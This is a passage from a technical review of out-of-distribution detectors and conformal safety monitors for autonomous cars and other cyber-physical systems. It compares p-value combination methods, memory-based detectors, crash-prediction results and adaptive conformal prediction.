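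Kaur and colleagues also measured the false alarm rate on the normal videos from the skid data, using five transformations per window. With one window from each of 14 calibration recordings, as the theorem requires, the rate stayed well below every threshold from 5% to 50%. But with 14 calibration windows, every p-value is a multiple of 1/15, and this rounding makes the p-values too large on average. That lowers the false alarm rate and can hide an excess of alarms caused by dependence.

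A second check removed most of the rounding by using all the overlapping windows from 34 recordings, about 862 in total. Over five random splits of the data, the average false alarm rate closely followed the threshold. A similar check on about 2,800 windows from the simulated drives gave a similar result. This is evidence that dependence had little effect on the false alarm rate in these data. But overlapping windows from one recording are not independent, so the check did not reproduce the theorem's setting. It also used only five transformations, while the main experiments used 20 or 100, and combining more positively correlated p-values increases the excess of false alarms.

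Even a correct proof would cover only one window. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for a whole sequence would require independent calibration data for each window, but a running monitor compares every new window with the same stored calibration scores.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calculated how much harm shared calibration data can do. If the calibration scores are unusually low, every new input looks stranger than it should, so all the p-values fall together. With N calibration inputs, the correlation between any two p-values is only 1/(N + 2), but these correlations add up when Fisher's method combines many p-values. For large samples, a test with a nominal 5% false alarm rate that combines three times as many new inputs as there are calibration inputs has an average false alarm rate of 20.5%, and the rate exceeds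 70% for the worst tenth of calibration sets.

Bates and colleagues also derived a correction. Fisher's method normally raises an alarm when −2 × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₘ) exceeds a critical value c. The corrected test replaces c with

c × √(1 + m/N) − 2m × (√(1 + m/N) − 1),

where m is the number of new inputs. As *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) notes, the proof covers the limit in which m and N both grow large, which is far from 13 recordings. The correction also assumes that the new inputs are independent of each other. CODiT's p-values all come from one window, so it cannot simply adopt this formula.

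### Repairs for dependent p-values

iDECODe's approach offers one way out. A designer could compute the Fisher value for the new window, treat it as a score instead of a p-value, compute it in the same way for one window from each calibration recording, and rank the new value among the results. The conformal bound would then hold for a single window, however strongly the n rounds depend on each other.

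Yang and colleagues took a different route for their detector based on stored examples. They point out that Fisher's method needs independent p-values and that the frames in a window are dependent, so they combine the frames' p-values with the harmonic mean:

H = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ)

If all the p-values are 0.2, H is also 0.2, however many there are. The smallest values dominate H, so nine p-values of 0.5 and one of 0.004 give about 0.037. *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests* (Wilson, 2019) proposed the method for genetics, where researchers run millions of related tests. H is not exactly a p-value, so the cutoff has to be slightly stricter than the desired false alarm rate. For a 5% rate, Wilson gives a cutoff of 0.040 for ten p-values and 0.036 for a hundred.

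Statisticians disagree about how well this works under dependence. Wilson describes the method as robust to positive dependence, and Yang and colleagues rely on this for their bound, but the derivation of the cutoffs assumes independence. Another result extends the cutoffs to dependent tests in the limit of very small false alarm rates, provided that an extremely small p-value in one test does not make an equally small one likely in another. That condition is doubtful for consecutive video frames, because a strange frame is usually followed by another.

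Jelle Goeman, Jonathan Rosenblatt and Thomas Nichols simulated dependent tests that met the condition but still found a false alarm rate of 9% with a 5% target. Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang derived a cutoff that is safe under any dependence and, for large n, equals the desired rate divided by about ln n. In *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests* (2020), Wilson replied that this cutoff usually detected less in simulations than the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by n. Wilson still recommends the original cutoff as a good compromise, but calculates that with 1,000 tests and a 1% target, the worst possible dependence would raise the false alarm rate about sixfold. Yang and colleagues' bound is therefore only approximate for dependent frames.

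Kaur, Yang, Sokolsky and Lee extended CODiT from fixed windows to recordings of any length in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024). The extended detector slides CODiT's window along the recording, computes a Fisher value at each position and merges these values into one. The researchers tested four merging rules on driving and gait data: the harmonic, arithmetic and geometric means and the Bonferroni method. They also compared the rules' false alarm rates on the driving data.

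Vovk and Wang, whom the 2024 paper cites, give factors that make each mean valid however the values depend on one another. The table applies these factors to two invented recordings of 100 windows. In the first, one window has a Fisher value of 0.00005 and the rest have 0.5. In the second, every window has a Fisher value of 0.005.

| Merging rule | One very strange window | Every window fairly strange |
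|---|---|---|
| Smallest value × 100 (Bonferroni) | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Harmonic mean × ln 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Geometric mean × 2.72 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The harmonic factor is an approximation for large numbers of windows and is somewhat too lenient for 100 windows. The Bonferroni method suits brief events such as a skid, while the arithmetic and geometric means suit lasting changes such as fog. The harmonic mean detects both, though less strongly than the best rule for each.

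These factors account for overlapping windows and shared calibration recordings, but only if each window's Fisher value is valid. If dependence among the n rounds has made those values too small, merging them does not correct the error. A designer could also replace Fisher's method inside each window with one of the safe merging rules. But a mean of p-values cannot be smaller than the smallest of them, so with 13 calibration recordings the result could never fall below 1/14.

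Ranking the Fisher values has the same limit. It needs at least 20 independent calibration recordings to raise any alarm at a 5% threshold. The gait detector would therefore need at least 20 healthy people for calibration alone, but the whole dataset has only 16.

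## Comparing inputs with stored examples, and predicting crashes directly

iDECODe and CODiT score an input by a neural network's error on a prediction task, so their alarms don't tell an engineer what was strange about it. The memory-based detector of Yang and colleagues stores a small set of typical training images and compares each new camera frame with them. If even the most similar stored image looks very different, the frame is probably unfamiliar, and an engineer can put the two side by side to see why. The 2022 version judged single images and, according to the University of Pennsylvania, won a Distinguished Paper Award at the International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems. The 2024 version judges windows of frames and adds a bound on false alarms.

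### From 2,000 images to 141

The detector compares images with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of how alike two pictures look to people. For each small patch of the two images, it computes

SSIM = [(2ab + c₁) / (a² + b² + c₁)] × [(2k + c₂) / (s² + t² + c₂)],

where a and b are the average brightness of the patch in each image, s² and t² are the variances, k is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable. Identical patches score 1. The detector combines the patches into one figure for the whole image and converts it into a distance, which is zero for identical images.

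It then chooses the stored images, which Yang and colleagues call memories:

1. Pick a training image at random, store it, and set aside every image within a distance d of it.
2. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left.
3. Try swapping one stored image for another training image. Keep the swap if it reduces the total distance from all training images to their nearest stored ones. Repeat a fixed number of times.
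4. Start again from new random images several times, and keep the best set.

The designer chooses d, which determines how many images are stored. Setting d to 0.2 reduced a set of about 2,000 images from the braking simulator to 141. This took about 10 minutes, while training the Vanderbilt autoencoder took about three hours. Every stored image is one of the originals, whereas k-means, a more common clustering method, would produce averages of several images, which may not look like any road.

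A new frame's non-conformity score is its distance to the nearest stored image. The detector turns that score into a p-value using 1,000 calibration images, then combines the p-values of six consecutive frames with the harmonic mean. The detector can also skip many comparisons. If stored images A and B are 0.6 apart and the new frame is 0.1 from A, the frame must be at least 0.5 from B, so B cannot be the nearest image and the detector does not need to measure its distance.

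To explain an alarm, the detector marks the pixels where the frame differs most from its nearest stored image. In the bicycle example, it marks the cyclist. Yang and colleagues suggest that these marks could help a driver decide whether to take over, but they did not test this with drivers.

Many of the 1,000 calibration images resemble each other because they came from only about 20 drives, and this further weakens the bound on false alarms. Still, over ten random splits of the data, the average false alarm rate on windows stayed within every chosen limit from 1% to 20%.

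### The braking tests

Yang and colleagues ran the detector on the Vanderbilt braking simulator with a 1% limit on false alarms per window. The table shows how many OOD drives the detector missed and its average delay in frames.

| OOD condition | Missed, memory-based | Missed, Vanderbilt | Delay, memory-based | Delay, Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0 of 74 | 0 of 74 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
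| Night | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fog | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Snow | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Bicycle ahead | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Both detectors caught every OOD drive. The memory-based detector flagged none of the 26 normal drives, while the Vanderbilt detector flagged two. The memory-based detector took 19 milliseconds per frame, and the Vanderbilt detector took 56, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames. These times come from a workstation graphics card, not a computer in a car. The memory-based detector was slower to react in snow, which Yang and colleagues say is because it waits for a full window.

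Twenty-six normal drives are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 11% of normal drives would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 26.

The Vanderbilt detector's AUROC was between 95 and 99 at night and in fog and snow, so its near-chance results in CODiT's tests were probably due in large part to the data or the settings.

A β-VAE detector scored snowy drives higher than normal ones almost without exception (AUROC 99.2), but it missed all 27 snowy drives because its alarm threshold was too high. Users of the memory-based detector choose a false alarm rate instead of a raw score threshold, which makes this mistake less likely.

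### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

In the bicycle test, the unfamiliar input was also dangerous, but in a test with painted roads, unfamiliar input was only sometimes dangerous. Lines painted across a right-hand bend can mislead a neural network that steers a simulated car directly from camera images. The car followed the lines and hit a fence in 64 of 105 runs, and took the bend safely in the other 41.

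The memory-based detector flagged all 105 altered runs. In the runs that crashed, it did so an average of 60 frames before the crash. It was perfect as an OOD detector, but only 61% of the runs it flagged crashed, so it predicted crashes no better than an alarm that went off in every altered run. At stricter thresholds, it flagged slightly fewer altered runs but still flagged every run that crashed, so how unusual the inputs were gave some indication of the risk of a crash.

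One could defend the 41 other alarms on the grounds that a driver would want to know about misleading lines even if the car happened to get around the bend. That defence would not work for alarms about an unusual building or a new billboard, which might look just as unfamiliar to the detector.

Yang and colleagues also tested crash prediction on a small autonomous car with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected light. The car's controller was trained in simulation, where the beams always come back correctly. In a real corridor, shiny walls deflect some of the beams, and the car may then detect open space where there is a wall. The detector compares images, so it turns each scan, a single line of distances, into a picture by repeating the line. It needed only 24 or 41 stored scans and took at most 4 milliseconds per scan.

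Of 236 test runs, 55 ended in a crash. Depending on the settings, the detector warned of 75% to 91% of the crashes, on average 14 to 25 time steps ahead, and 18% to 41% of its crash alarms were false. Yang and colleagues call this last figure the "false prediction rate", but it is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of safe runs with a false alarm. It corresponds to roughly 10 to 35 false alarms in about 180 safe runs. For the Vanderbilt detector, 77% of alarms were false, about the same share as if it had raised an alarm in every run.

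The safe runs also took place in the real corridor, so they differed from the simulated training data. An ideal OOD detector would have flagged every run, safe or not, and been useless for predicting crashes. The memory-based detector was useful because it flagged only the runs that differed more from the training data.

The opposite error is also possible, since a car can drive into a wall at a familiar corner. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) make a related criticism of OOD detection for object detectors, which can miss a pedestrian or a worker without warning. They point out that recognizing an unfamiliar image does not directly predict such a failure.

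### A balancing pole that copes with the unfamiliar

The Penn group came to the same conclusion. To demonstrate it, Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They counted the system as safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole stayed within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. They then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting.

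For many settings, the movements of the cart and pole became very improbable given the training runs, but the pole stayed up, so an alarm based on unfamiliarity would often have interrupted a working controller. The network performed well on average with heavier and lighter poles, but worse as gravity increased and for a certain range of pole lengths.

The pole-balancing experiment proves that unfamiliarity and failure don't always occur together, but not how often one occurs without the other in a car. Balancing a pole is also an easy task, and Lin and colleagues measured unfamiliarity with a simple density estimate instead of one of the group's own detectors.

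### Predicting the margin of safety

Their 2025 monitor therefore asks for a safety rule and predicts whether the system is about to break it. The designer writes the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. For the small car, the rule is that it must stay more than 0.3 metres from every obstacle over the next few steps. The rule's robustness value, or margin, is

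ρ = (smallest distance to any obstacle during those steps) − 0.3.

A positive margin means that the car obeys the rule. At each step, the monitor works as follows.

1. A neural network predicts the car's next five states from its last five. Each state consists of position, speed and heading.
2. The monitor computes the predicted margin, ρ̂, from those states.
3. It subtracts an error allowance, C, and raises an alarm if the result is negative.
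4. Once the five steps have passed, it computes the true margin ρ and records the error ρ̂ − ρ, which is positive if the prediction was too optimistic.

If the predicted margin is 0.20 metres and the allowance is 0.25, for instance, the result is −0.05 and the monitor raises an alarm.

Ordinary conformal prediction would set the allowance once, from calibration data, and would need the new data to come from the same distribution. The monitor uses adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021. It sets C so that a fraction 1 − δₜ of the recorded errors lie at or below it, and then adjusts δₜ:

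δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the target failure rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Each failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes the allowance larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. One failure cancels nine successes, so the failure rate settles at about one in ten steps.

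A large allowance causes many false alarms, so the monitor is also designed to predict more accurately. It saves the cases with large errors, sorts them into clusters of similar movements and trains a new predictor for each cluster. While the car drives, the monitor uses the predictor that best fits the recent movements. It keeps the original predictor because, in one test, a retrained network improved at corners but got worse on straight sections.

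### Better recall, more false alarms

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated cars. One drives around a square of corridors using 21 LiDAR rays, and the OOD conditions remove some rays or add noise to them. The other drives on a two-lane track, with one other car present during training and up to five during testing.

Recall is the share of rule violations that the monitor predicts, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The table shows averages over ten trials.

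| Condition | Measure | No allowance | Ordinary conformal | Adaptive | Adaptive, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five LiDAR rays missing | Recall | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| | Precision | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Noisy LiDAR | Recall | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| | Precision | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Five other cars | Recall | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| | Precision | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

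The full monitor predicted nearly all violations in every condition. With five rays missing, it gave 4.75 steps of warning on average, out of a possible five, compared with 3.13 for ordinary conformal prediction. But it raised more false alarms in two of the three conditions. With five other cars, 41% of its alarms were false.

With five rays missing, adaptive conformal prediction alone did not raise recall. The whole gain came from retraining, for which Lin and colleagues ran 4,000 passes over saved examples from that same fault. The recall of 0.94 therefore applies to a car that has already had the fault and been retrained on it, and 0.56 is a better estimate for a car that has the fault for the first time.

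The comparison also leaves out OOD detectors. In *Distribution Shift in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee and Lin call direct safety monitoring less conservative than detecting distribution shift. The cart-and-pole example makes this plausible, but Lin and colleagues did not run CODiT or the memory-based detector on the same drives, so they have not measured how many needless alarms the new monitor avoids.

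They did compare it with robust conformal prediction, which accounts for a limited amount of shift. The actual shift exceeded that limit in every condition, even on supposedly familiar drives, and the robust method's allowance was large enough only 36% to 52% of the time. The ordinary method's allowance was large enough 64% to 92% of the time. This baseline may not have worked as intended, because a robust method should set at least as large an allowance as the ordinary one from the same calibration data.

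### A guarantee about averages

The adaptive method's guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution of the data. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average of eₜ = δ + (δ₁ − δₜ₊₁ at the last step) / (γT).

If δₜ falls below zero, the method makes the allowance unlimited, so the next step cannot be a failure and δₜ rises again. δₜ therefore never drops below −γ. Since δₜ starts at δ, the average failure rate can exceed δ by at most (δ + γ)/(γT), which is 21/T with the values Lin and colleagues chose.

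The method aims for 90% coverage, meaning that the allowance is large enough in 90% of steps. It guarantees coverage of about 88% over 1,000 steps and 79.5% over 200 steps, the maximum length of the corridor runs. It guarantees nothing over the first 23 steps. Measured coverage stayed within the theoretical limits in all the simulations.

The bound is on an average over time, so the failures could all happen at sharp corners, where accurate predictions matter most. Good coverage also doesn't guarantee good recall. With five rays missing, ordinary conformal prediction had 88% coverage, close to the target, but predicted only 56% of the violations. Most steps are far from any wall, where a large enough allowance counts toward coverage but doesn't prevent crashes.

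The monitor receives the true margin five steps late, so eₜ compares the current allowance with the error of a prediction made five steps earlier. The sum above limits how often the allowance is smaller than that earlier error, but it does not strictly limit how often the allowance is too small for the current prediction. The two rates should be similar if errors change slowly.

A more serious limitation is that Lin and colleagues assume the monitor has perfect information about the map, the car's state and the position of every obstacle. They do this to separate safety monitoring from perception, and in the simulator they can read off the positions. But in the braking example, the failure is in perception. If the monitor relied on the network's wrong distance to the bicycle, it would compute a comfortable margin. It would also check its earlier predictions against wrong distances, so it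 might never detect the error and enlarge the allowance. The memory-based detector needs no distance estimate and flagged every bicycle.

Speed is a further obstacle. Lin and Lee write that the monitor needs to become more efficient before it can run in real time.

### Correcting the input and adapting the model

*DC4L* (Lin, Jang and colleagues, 2023) addresses what a machine should do after an alarm. Its program, SuperStAR, tries to repair images before they reach a classifier. It compares a batch of incoming images with clean ones using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to reshape one distribution into another. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then picks up to five corrections from eight options, such as noise filters, contrast adjustments and doing nothing.

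On photographs with one kind of simulated camera noise, SuperStAR raised a standard classifier's accuracy from 28.6% to 42.8%. Accuracy on clean photographs was 74.5%, so SuperStAR recovered a little under a third of the loss. On snowy photographs it lowered accuracy by one to two points. It did not change foggy photographs, although a single contrast adjustment would have raised one classifier's accuracy by about four points. SuperStAR also has to collect many shifted images before it can act, so it might suit an hour of bad weather but not a bicycle that has just appeared.

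*Safeguarding AI Systems Against Unexpected Inputs* (Yang, 2025), a Penn doctoral thesis supervised by Lee, uses the memory-based detector's stored examples both to reject unfamiliar inputs and to adapt models to new distributions. The thesis also covers a multilingual filter for harmful prompts to language models, and the classification of acne lesions under natural changes in the data.

An input's unfamiliarity may still help predict safety. Ivan Ruchkin, who has written papers with Lee and Sokolsky, now works on this at the University of Florida. Safe Autonomous Systems' *New preprint* (2026) describes a method by Ruchkin and colleagues that combines several anomaly scores to predict how confident one can be that a system will stay safe. They report that it also works for kinds of anomaly it was not trained on.
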